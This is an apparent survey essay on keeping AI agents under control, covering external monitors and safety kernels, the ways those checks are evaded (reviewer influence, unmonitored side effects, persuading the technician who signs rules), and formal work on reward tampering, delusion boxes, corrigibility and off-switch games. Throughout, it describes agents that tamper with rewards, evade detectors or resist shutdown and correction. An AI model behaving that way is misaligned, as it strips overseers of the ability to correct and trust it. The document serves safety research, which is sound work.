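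The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is the best-known case of a system that lost its independent safeguards. On earlier models, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, software mainly made manual operation more convenient. The Therac-25 was controlled entirely by software, and its designers had removed many of the hardware interlocks, so safety depended almost wholly on the software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which led to deaths and serious injuries. A 2012 blog post, *The Therac-25 is a computerized device that delivers radiation treatment*, adds that the preceding model, the Therac-20, had the same software flaws but that its interlocks mechanically prevented overdoses. If that is right, the interlocks also hid the flaws, and nobody could tell from the Therac-20's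 safety record how much its safety depended on the interlocks.

The Therac-25 case supports independent checks, but such checks can unintentionally lose their independence. Leveson observes in a later retrospective, *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in use. The case is also not typical. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as a situation the designers overlooked, and not from coding errors. A separate checker helps when the agent's software is wrong, but if the same people wrote the checker's rules and overlooked the same situation, it will approve the action that causes the accident.

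### Two designs from 2026

Recent designs apply these ideas to AI agents on ordinary computers, but they differ in what they isolate. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) isolates the agent by running the language model in a process with no access to files or the command line. The model can only propose actions to a separate engine, which checks them and carries out the ones it approves. At each launch, the agent's process tries several actions that its confinement should block, such as writing a file. If any of them succeeds, the system does not start.

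Dobrin and Chmiel isolate the checker, which they call a kernel. The agent keeps its tools, but the operator places four checkpoints between it and any consequential action. Each checkpoint can refuse independently, and the kernel behind them runs as a separate process. The protection works only if the operator leaves no route around the checkpoints, so an automatic test rejects any installation that is missing a checkpoint.

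Parallax's checker applies fixed rules first, then a pattern matcher together with a trained classifier. It sends harder cases to a second language model and, if that model's result is uncertain, to a person. If the person does not answer within five minutes, the engine refuses the action. The kernel has a narrower task in its main test. It must block changes to a protected set of components unless the operator has signed an approval.

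Fokou tested Parallax by sending harmful tool calls straight to the checker, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. This was necessary because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models had refused to propose the harmful actions in earlier trials, so those trials measured the models' training and not the checker. Dobrin and Chmiel built an adversary that repeatedly tried to rewrite the protected parts of a self-improving system, including the kernel, and ran it on a replica of a working installation.

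| | Parallax (Fokou) | Unfireable Safety Kernel (Dobrin and Chmiel) |
|---|---|---|
| What it isolates | The agent, which cannot act except through the engine | The checker, which sits on the only route to consequential actions |
| Main attack test | 280 harmful tool calls | 704 attempts to change protected components |
| Attacks blocked | 277 by default; 280 at the strictest setting | 704 |
| Legitimate actions refused | 0 of 50 by default; 18 of 50 at the strictest setting | 0 of 296 |
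| Further test | 12 cases designed to need a person's approval, of which 4 reached one | 6,240 authorization exchanges with no successful bypass |

With its emergency stop engaged, the kernel rejected another 300 changes, 91 of them harmless. This is the right result, because an emergency stop should halt everything.

The kernel scored perfectly partly because it answers an easier question. Whether a change touches a protected component has a definite answer, but whether deleting a temporary file is harmful depends on what the file is for. All three attacks that got past Parallax were ambiguous in this way. By default, its classifier skips seven types of action, such as sending email, because it raises too many false alarms on them. Turning it on for every type caught the three attacks but also blocked 36% of legitimate actions. Few people would leave a safeguard on if it blocked a third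 of their ordinary work.

Both sets of figures come from the designers' own tests. Early tests of Parallax exposed gaps in its rules, which Fokou closed before taking the final measurements. Parallax's success rate against unfamiliar attacks may therefore be lower. Dobrin and Chmiel have not yet hired outside attackers, and they assume the adversary cannot read the operator's signing key.

Their machine-checked proof is also limited. Of the actual code, it covers only the function that determines whether a client may contact the kernel again after a failure, which has just twelve possible combinations of inputs. They tested the code that applies policies and verifies signatures but did not prove it correct. When they translated the kernel from Python to Rust, both versions gave identical results on 1,000 test requests, but after deployment, the first run of a more thorough daily comparison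 found nine differences. Anderson described this limit of testing in 1972, warning that attack teams can reveal flaws but that a system's security remains unknown if they find none.

### False inputs

Separation protects the checker's code and rules but doesn't ensure that its inputs are accurate, so a pallet parked in front of the camera would still cause it to give the wrong result. *Agenra* describes a similar problem in office software. If a monitor looks up a recipient in a trusted directory that an attacker has altered, it will follow its rule correctly and approve the wrong address.

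Genuine instructions can cause harm too. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested an external monitor that accepts only signed records and limits each authorization to certain files. It rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned. Across 1,350 trials, the agents tried 83 times to delete files outside the authorized set and never succeeded. But in another 42 trials, a party with valid authorization tried to get the agent to delete files within the permitted area, and succeeded in 31. The monitor could verify the party's permission but could not check whether the owner wanted the files deleted. Leong cautions that the successful checks follow fixed rules, so the results show that the code works as designed but do not estimate how well it would resist an attacker who adapts.

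One defense is to track where each value came from and keep information from untrusted sources out of sensitive actions. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, instead tests whether a value is physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine. On the warehouse robot, it might reject a battery reading that rose while the robot was driving uphill. The two defenses catch different errors, so a designer can use both. A plausible false reading from the usual sensor could still pass both checks, and a second sensor of a different type would guard against that better.

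### Language models as monitors

*Tether* (2026) reports that many commercial agents have a second language model review commands before they run, because fixed rules cannot anticipate every command. The reviewer can consider cases that no rule covers. However, it reads text that the agent produced, which may influence its verdict even if the agent cannot change the reviewer's code. Li and colleagues found that one such permission monitor received text that the agent controlled.

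Fokou limits this influence by showing the reviewer only the proposed action, without the conversation that led to it. The reviewer also has to repeat a secret code in its answer. If the code is missing, the engine blocks the action, on the assumption that something in it has interfered with the review. But without the conversation, the reviewer lacks the context it would need to judge ambiguous cases, including the three it got wrong. Settling as many cases as possible before they reach the reviewer helps. In Fokou's tests, the rules, pattern matcher and classifier dealt with about 74% of the attacks.

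### Effects outside the monitored channel

A monitor that examines tool calls checks the action the agent declares, which may differ from what happens next. Zou and colleagues point out that a tool can start another program whose behavior the original check does not cover. Similarly, Parallax checks the command that runs a script but not the script's contents. Fokou proposes tracking which files the agent wrote and examining them more closely before they run.

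Other designs place the monitor closer to where the agent's actions take effect. *Kairos* (2026) puts the agent in an isolated environment and checks everything that crosses the boundary, whichever tool the agent used. *Tether* runs commands on a protected copy of the files and records the requests each command makes to the operating system. It translates these requests into simple actions, such as "copy" or "upload", and applies its rules to those actions. Either method would treat a file change the same way whether it came from an editing tool or the command line.

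Working on a copy also lets the monitor discard a bad change before it affects the original. Parallax similarly saves a file's contents before the agent overwrites or deletes it. Neither technique can recall an email or reverse a payment, so the check has to come before those actions, and Fokou recommends asking a person.

Conversation with the technician who signs the checker's rule files is much harder to monitor. Kairos does not hold back the agent's replies to its user, and neither Parallax nor the Unfireable Safety Kernel is designed to stop an agent from persuading someone to act on its behalf. Such persuasion is one way a superintelligent system might get the outside help that Yampolskiy expects. If an agent convinced the technician that a safety rule was a mistake, the signature on the new rule file would be genuine, and the checker would load it.

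## The case for agents with no reason to tamper

A frozen module and a separate checker both rely on a barrier that the agent cannot cross. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a capable agent would treat such barriers as "problems to solve" whenever changing itself served its goals. If the operating system kept the agent away from its own code, the agent would look for a way around. If its designers gave it an aversion to changing its code, it could build a second agent to run the changed version, or add a layer on top of its program and make the changes there. Everitt and colleagues likewise do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. They would instead remove the incentive, so that an agent able to tamper would gain nothing by doing so.

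### Two predictions about rational agents

Researchers disagreed about whether a rational agent would have this incentive. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) expects any sufficiently advanced AI system to try to preserve its goals unless its designers counteract this tendency. An agent judges possible futures by its current goals, and if it replaced them, its later actions would serve the new ones. An agent that loves books would therefore refuse a change that made it want to burn them.

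Others expected the agent to seize its reward. Yampolskiy reports the view that any system able to understand and change itself would give itself points directly and stop doing anything useful. He regards the problem as unsolved for capable systems and warns that such a system might subdue or even kill people to keep control of its reward.

Omohundro's own example suggests how both could be right. A chess robot keeps a count of its wins in a memory register. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, the easiest method is to increase the number without playing. But if its goal is to win games, changing the number doesn't help it win.

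### The 2016 theorem

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modeled the dispute mathematically. At every step, the agent in their model chooses both an ordinary action and the utility function that its next version will use. A utility function scores histories of actions and observations, and here serves as the reward function. They deliberately exaggerated the agent's powers by letting it make any change at any time.

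Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of doing so.

Suppose careful play earns 0.5 per step on average, careless play earns 0.05, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. An endless run of steps worth x each then has a total value of x(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10x. The three kinds of agent in the paper would compare the options like this:

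| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects future moves to come from | Value of playing on | Value of the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either version; the result is the same | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current self | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | Its changed self | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, since its future self will give every position the highest score. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options and might type the command by accident. The realistic agent rejects the command because it foresees that its changed self would be satisfied with any position, play carelessly, and lose games.

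According to the theorem about realistic agents, every version such an agent turns itself into will act as well, by the original utility function, as the original would have. The proof starts with a version that acts optimally. That version rejects any successor that would act worse in some situation that could arise, because choosing it would lower the expected score and keeping the present version would not. Any successor it does choose must therefore act optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, and designers do not have to add a penalty for self-modification.

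Everitt, Filan and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees its effects and judges the future by its current utility function. Their theorem proves the "if" part, while the "only if" part rests on the failures of the hedonistic and ignorant agents. Omohundro's prediction fits the realistic agent, but the opposite prediction fits the hedonistic agent, which resembles what ordinary reinforcement learning aims to produce, since that method maximizes whatever reward the agent receives.

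The paper points out limits to this result. The agent could still alter the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. A realistic agent also protects whatever utility function it starts with, even a wrong one, and may resist its designers' corrections. It may remove features that its designers built in to make it explore or keep learning its goals, because those features can lower its score by its current goals.

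Yampolskiy objects that no real agent has the necessary foresight. An agent that predicted the effects of each change with 99% accuracy would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 changes right, if its errors were independent, and Yampolskiy expects a superintelligent machine to make trillions of decisions per second. This probably overstates the danger, because few of those decisions would be about self-modification and the agent could decline any change it did not understand. But the theorem depends on perfect rationality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that sometimes choose a worse action, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the world or discount the future at the wrong rate. They found that self-modification can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially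 and gradually misalign an agent that started with the right goals.

### Tracing incentives in a diagram

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues look for incentives to tamper with causal influence diagrams. A square in such a diagram stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward, and a circle for anything else that matters. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. For the warehouse robot, two of the paths from decision to reward would be:

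- action → parcels at the loading bay → reward
- action → evaluator's settings θ → reward

The robot does its job through the first path and tampers through the second. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. If the designers remove every path through θ, they remove the incentive to change θ, however capable the agent becomes. But a path through θ does not guarantee an incentive. If θ already gave the maximum reward in every situation, the robot would gain nothing by changing it.

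Some things affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions. The agent's only reason to influence them is to learn more from them. For example, a robot might clean its camera lens to see better.

### Rocks and diamonds

The grid of rocks and diamonds shows how these paths affect behavior. The agent's reward at each step is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

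The correct settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and the agent starts with them reversed. Two squares on the grid represent the settings, and stepping on one switches its setting between +1 and −1. Stepping on the user's square corrects both settings.

A standard agent maximizes the total reward it will actually receive over time, where the reward at each step is R(Sₜ; θₜ). It steps on the diamond setting to make both objects worth +1 and delivers everything it can find.

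The alternative is current-reward optimization, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for a program that could rewrite any part of itself. At time k, the agent scores all future states with its current settings, R(Sₜ; θₖ). It cannot change θₖ, because those settings were in place before it acted. But if the settings change later, the agent will pursue something else, and designers have to choose whether its plans account for this.

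An agent that plans around future changes is essentially the realistic agent of 2016, which avoids the user and delivers rocks. It does this because, as the diagram shows, its present action can affect the future settings, which can affect its future actions and, through them, the states that it scores today. *The Veto Variable* extends this reasoning to human overseers, whom such an agent may have a reason to influence if they stand in the way of its goal.

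An agent that ignores future changes plans as if its current settings would govern all its later actions, so it has no incentive to influence its future settings. At first it too intends to deliver rocks, but the direct route crosses the user's square, and the agent has no reason to avoid it. The user corrects the settings, and at the next step the agent plans with the new ones and goes for diamonds.

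If the grid held one rock and one diamond, the outcomes would be:

| Agent | Final settings (diamond, rock) | Delivers | Reward received per step | Reward under the correct settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | Both | 2 | 0 |
| Plans around future changes | −1, +1 | Rock | 1 | −1 |
| Ignores future changes | +1, −1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The third agent closely resembles the ignorant agent of 2016. Indifference to self-modification was a defect in the earlier agent because it might damage itself by accident, but in the third agent it lets the user correct a mistake. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

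Indifference has drawbacks even when it works. The agent neither avoids the user nor seeks the user out, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would keep delivering rocks. If the correction came late, the agent would first fill the goal area with rocks and then have to clear them out. Another approach is to use a learning process that the agent cannot influence, which lets it plan for corrections without resisting them.

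The choice of training algorithm may unintentionally determine whether an agent has a reason to tamper. Earlier analyses that Everitt and colleagues cite suggest that some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, take future changes into account. Q-learning instead assumes that the agent will take the action that currently looks best, and may naturally ignore such changes.

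### Three assumptions

These results depend on assumptions about the reward function, which Everitt and colleagues state as arrows missing from the diagram.

The reward function has to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may have a reason to change it to influence them. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that adds a desire for costly revenge to its utility function and lets its opponents see this, so that its threats become credible. A utility function can also affect the world by taking up space, and Omohundro mentions one so large that the agent deletes parts of it to save memory.

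The reward function must also be state-based, meaning that it scores the condition of the world and not the settings themselves. Omohundro describes an odd utility function that breaks this rule. It counts how long the utility function stored in the agent has the value zero, so the agent does best by overwriting the stored function with zero.

If an agent plans around future changes, the argument that it has no reason to tamper also requires that the settings carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter them to see how the user reacts. This assumption is unnecessary for an agent that ignores future changes, because such an agent plans as if it would never see the later settings.

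*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a formal test for whether a goal rewards its own replacement. The test caps the value of any future in which the goal has changed at the value of the same future with the goal preserved. If this cap alters which actions are best, the goal gave the agent an incentive to tamper. Omohundro's revenge-seeker would fail the test if it changed its goal only to gain the extra value from the change.

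### The delusion box

Current-reward optimization protects the settings but not the evaluator's inputs. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

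Suppose the agent believes with probability P that the box exists, and expects an average reward of r without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent always gets the maximum reward of 1 when there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

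Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the delusion box. An agent with a fixed goal would show itself the observations that count as success, and an agent that values correct predictions would feed itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on the box, because it cuts off new information. They add that if the environment can also change the agent's code, a reinforcement-learning agent with the box may behave just like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

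Everitt and colleagues built the problem into their grid. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and the evaluator counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. Visiting a certain square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

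An agent that shares its camera with the evaluator has some reason not to tamper with the camera, because it needs the camera to find its way. That reason disappears if the evaluator has its own camera. A separate sensor, which a security engineer might recommend as a protection, can therefore strengthen the incentive to tamper with the evaluator's view.

### Scoring what the agent believes

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes computing an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of from its observations. He uses his dogs as an example. He cannot see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and this belief satisfies his wish for them to be happy. A film of happy dogs would change what he sees but not what he believes about his own dogs.

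He tests the idea on a small artificial world with three hidden switches that follow a repeating pattern, except that one switch has a 1% chance of breaking the pattern at each step. The agent can observe two of the switches and earns a point when it correctly matches the third. It can also overwrite its observations with anything. If it did, it would miss the breaks in the pattern, and its guesses about the third switch would gradually become no better than chance, which earns an average of 0.5 points per step. The agent can earn much more by continuing to observe the switches, so it doesn't overwrite its observations.

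This proof covers one example and depends on the element of chance. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need to watch. The designers also have to specify the goal before the agent has learned its model. A goal such as "John Smith is healthy" works only if the finished model contains something the agent can correctly identify as John Smith and his health.

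Everitt and colleagues analyze a similar design, in which the evaluator scores the agent's belief state, its internal summary of what it has observed and done. Such an agent might tamper with the model that produces its beliefs. To prevent this, they apply the same remedy as before and have the agent plan as if its current model would stay in use. If the model is private and the reward function fixed, the agent has no reason to change the model.

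The evaluator still has to read the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can exploit it by entering a belief state that the evaluator misinterprets. The agent's observations must also sometimes show how the task is going, since a belief cannot contain information the agent never received. The design removes an incentive to tamper, but it needs a more reliable evaluator than one that reads a scanner at the loading bay.

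### Decoupled approval

The results so far describe agents that maximize a known objective. In practice, developers train a neural network, and it can be hard to tell from the training algorithm what objective the network will pursue. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues therefore analyze the training itself in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020).

In this method, a supervisor rates how good an action would be, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent then only has to choose the action with the highest expected rating, without considering the ratings of later steps. This alone does not prevent tampering, because the agent may find an action that raises its own rating.

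Suppose the robot can either deliver a parcel, which the supervisor rates 5, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to every score recorded at that step. In standard training, the robot receives the recorded score for the action it takes. Delivering earns 5 and pressing earns 0 + 10 = 10, so the robot learns to press the button.

One remedy would be to have the supervisor rate each action before the robot carries it out, but the robot would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait. The robot draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. Training then adjusts the probability of the action that the supervisor rated. If the robot currently chooses each action half the time, four cases are equally likely:

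| Action taken | Action rated | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | Deliver | 5 |
| Deliver | Press | 0 |
| Press | Deliver | 15 |
| Press | Press | 10 |

The average score is (5 + 15)/2 = 10 for delivering and (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for pressing. Delivering leads by 5, as it would without the button. The lead is the same at any stage of training. If the robot presses with probability p, delivering averages 5 + 10p and pressing averages 10p, so the bonus cancels out of the difference.

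Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy gradients, a common training method that changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

score × ∇ log π(k)

where π(k) is the probability of the rated action k, and the gradient ∇ log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. The score is the true rating δ(k) plus a bonus c. Because the robot draws the two actions independently, c does not depend on k, and the average change is

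E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

The probabilities add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely. The last factor is therefore always zero, and only the true ratings remain.

In the example, suppose one parameter controls the robot's tendency to press, with the gradient 1 − p for pressing and −p for delivering. Before scaling by the learning rate, standard training at p = 0.5 changes the parameter by an average of 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 = +1.25, toward the button, while decoupled training changes it by an average of 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 = −1.25, away from the button. A single step of decoupled training can still move the parameter toward the button, as when the robot presses it and the supervisor happens to rate pressing, but such steps cancel out on average.

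### Tests in REALab

Ordinary simulators deliver rewards through a channel that the agent cannot touch, so they cannot show whether it would tamper. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduces a simulated 3D world in which feedback passes through physical objects. The distance between two blocks records each score. Pushing one block falsifies the next reading, and pushing the other falsifies all later readings.

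Uesato and colleagues trained agents in this world to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 point, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score shown by the blocks ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
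|---|---|---|
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably reflects accidental collisions. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. The Q-learning version needs a correction for how often the supervisor rates each action, and without it, tampering rose from 12% to 19%.

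Most of the improvement came from approval, before any decoupling. The approval agents moved blocks they came across on the way to an apple but did not seek them out, since training did not reward them for setting up later opportunities. *MONA* (2025) develops this idea to prevent multi-step reward hacking. It trains an agent to maximize only the reward for its next action, which includes approval that reflects longer-term effects. This helps less when one action can do a lot, such as an instruction that starts a long series of movements. The whole act of tampering may then fit into one step, which makes decoupling more important.

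The tampering detector, a neural network, caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent that had played no part in its training. But when Uesato and colleagues trained a new agent against it, the agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval did not need to recognize tampering, because the ratings came from a supervisor that ignored the blocks.

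### When the bonus does not cancel

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the supervisor's rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is too strict for many real situations. Some actions could raise only their own ratings. For example, an assistant that flatters its user may lead the user to approve of flattery without changing their opinion of anything else.

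Suppose the robot's button adds 10 points only when the supervisor is rating the button. Delivering always averages 5 points, while pressing averages 10p, where p is the fraction of the time the robot presses. Delivering therefore scores higher when p is below one half, and training moves the robot away from the button, but above one half training moves it toward the button. With a bonus of 100 points, that threshold falls to 5%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that their guarantee might survive in a weaker form if such actions are rare enough at every step, but they have not proved it.

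The ratings also have to be accurate. In REALab they came from a network already trained on the true rewards. The agents practiced for up to about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. A human supervisor would also have to foresee the long-term effects of each action, and decoupling makes this harder because the rated action is often one the robot does not take. The supervisor might watch the robot drive down aisle 5 but have to judge how well a turn into aisle 4 would have worked out.

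## The case for an evaluator that people can still correct

Designers rarely get a complicated evaluator right the first time. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) expects the first version of an advanced agent's goals and constraints to contain loopholes that people discover only after it is running. If the agent protects its settings from everyone, like the one that avoided its user and went on delivering rocks, people cannot fix the loopholes. Holtman therefore wants correctability, usually called corrigibility, which means that authorized people can change the agent's goals and constraints without the agent resisting.

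This is easy to arrange for limited machines. An engineer can fit a self-driving car with an emergency switch that none of its moving parts can reach. It is much harder for an agent that can build or take control of new equipment, and Holtman thinks an internet connection would give a sufficiently advanced agent that ability. The evaluator then has to resist tampering by a very capable agent while still allowing a technician to correct it. Correctability also offers only limited protection, because people might not survive the discovery of a serious loophole.

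### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked what would change if the agent wanted to serve a person but was unsure what that person wanted. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the principles behind this approach: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them.

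In the game, the robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Suppose the warehouse robot could take a new shortcut. It estimates a 60% chance that the shortcut is worth +10 to the staff and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. The supervisor knows which value is correct.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
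|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the supervisor allows the shortcut only if it is a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The robot keeps its off switch because it can learn from the supervisor's decision whether the shortcut is good. If the supervisor pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

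Real supervisors fall somewhere in between. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived the value of waiting for any rate of human error. If the supervisor makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e

With a 10% error rate, that is 4.6. Above about 43%, it is negative, and the robot prefers to switch itself off.

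The robot tolerates this much error from its supervisor only because it is so unsure of the shortcut's value. If it were 99% sure that the shortcut was worth +10, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting for a perfect supervisor would be worth 9.9. The benefit of waiting would fall to 0.2, and a supervisor who was wrong 2% of the time would eliminate that benefit. A robot that was certain would gain nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error would give it a reason to bypass the supervisor.

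A robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the robot judges how far to trust the person, and an overconfident robot will judge badly. Designers can't solve this by making it doubt everything, because a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The off-switch game also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information. If there were another, the robot might disable the switch, get the information there, and then decide what to do.

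### When the robot knows something the person does not

The supervisor in the example knows everything relevant about the shortcut. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's example, an assistant has code that would delete some files for a user. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

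| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs older code immediately and asks only about newer code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, so even a perfectly rational user does better here with an assistant that sometimes doesn't ask.

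If the assistant could tell the user everything it knows, it could always defer to the user without loss. Partial remedies are less dependable. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. Adding a limited communication channel can have the same effect.

### Mistakes in the robot's own reasoning

In these games, the robot bypasses the person only when doing so serves the person's interests. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines the case where the robot is wrong about those interests. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.

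In Carey's example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. The robot's reward formula has a 10% chance of containing a sign error, in which case the robot values the harmful outcome at +54. The faulty robot prefers the action in both cases, so it takes the action whatever the person says, even if ordered to shut down. It causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, while the best possible result of the game is 2.

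Carey then has the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order. The person tells the robot to take the safe alternative and shuts it down if it does anything else. The reward is 1 if the robot works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. Carey concludes that people should be able to rely on one small, verified module instead of getting all the robot's beliefs and its entire reward formula right. Anderson wanted the reference monitor to be small for much the same reason.

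The faulty robot may still avoid any situation in which the switch works. Designers could offer it a large reward for shutting down, but then it would shut down even when nothing was wrong. They could instead make that reward exactly equal to what the robot would have received by continuing past the switch. It would then gain nothing by refusing to shut down, but even a trivial benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts, could lead it to avoid the switch.

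### Learning that the agent cannot steer

An off switch stops a bad action but doesn't change the evaluator. To improve the evaluator, the agent has to learn from people, and it may be able to influence what they teach it.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking earns 10 points and medicine earns 1. If the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. They call a learning process riggable when the learner can influence what it learns in this way.

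They also trained agents in a small grid world with two parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents would have recommended medicine, the ordinary agent learned never to ask either of them. Until it asked, it weighted the two careers equally, so it went straight to the money. By its own count it earned 4.9 points, but under the correct reward function it earned −0.1.

Preventing the agent from changing the expected result of learning isn't enough. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player whose color depends on a coin toss and who is rewarded if that color wins. Before the toss, the player can arrange to be rewarded for the opponent's victory instead. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, but the player makes the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

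They therefore want learning to be uninfluenceable, so that facts outside the agent's control determine the right reward function and the agent can only discover those facts. If μ is a possible world, h is everything the agent has done and observed, and R is a reward function, then

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. The agent's actions affect what it finds out about the world, P(μ | h), but not which reward function is right in that world, P(R | μ). Everitt and colleagues analyze two ways to build such a process.

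In direct learning, the agent treats what people tell it as evidence about a hidden true goal. Suppose the warehouse robot is 50% sure that staff want it to stay out of a side aisle, and staff answer such questions correctly 90% of the time. If they say "stay out", its confidence rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. If it forged the answer, its confidence should stay at 50%, so it gains nothing from forgery. Such an agent also seeks people out. In the world of rocks and diamonds, it goes to the user as soon as it can, whereas the agent that ignores future changes meets the user only by chance.

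The weakness is that the designers have to supply the 90% figure, which relates people's answers to the true goal. The robot never observes that goal, so it cannot learn the relation from experience. If the designers assume that every answer is sincere, the robot will trust a corrupted one. If they underestimate how much a correction reveals about the goal, it may ignore a genuine one. The robot also has an incentive to gather information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user forcefully to get it.

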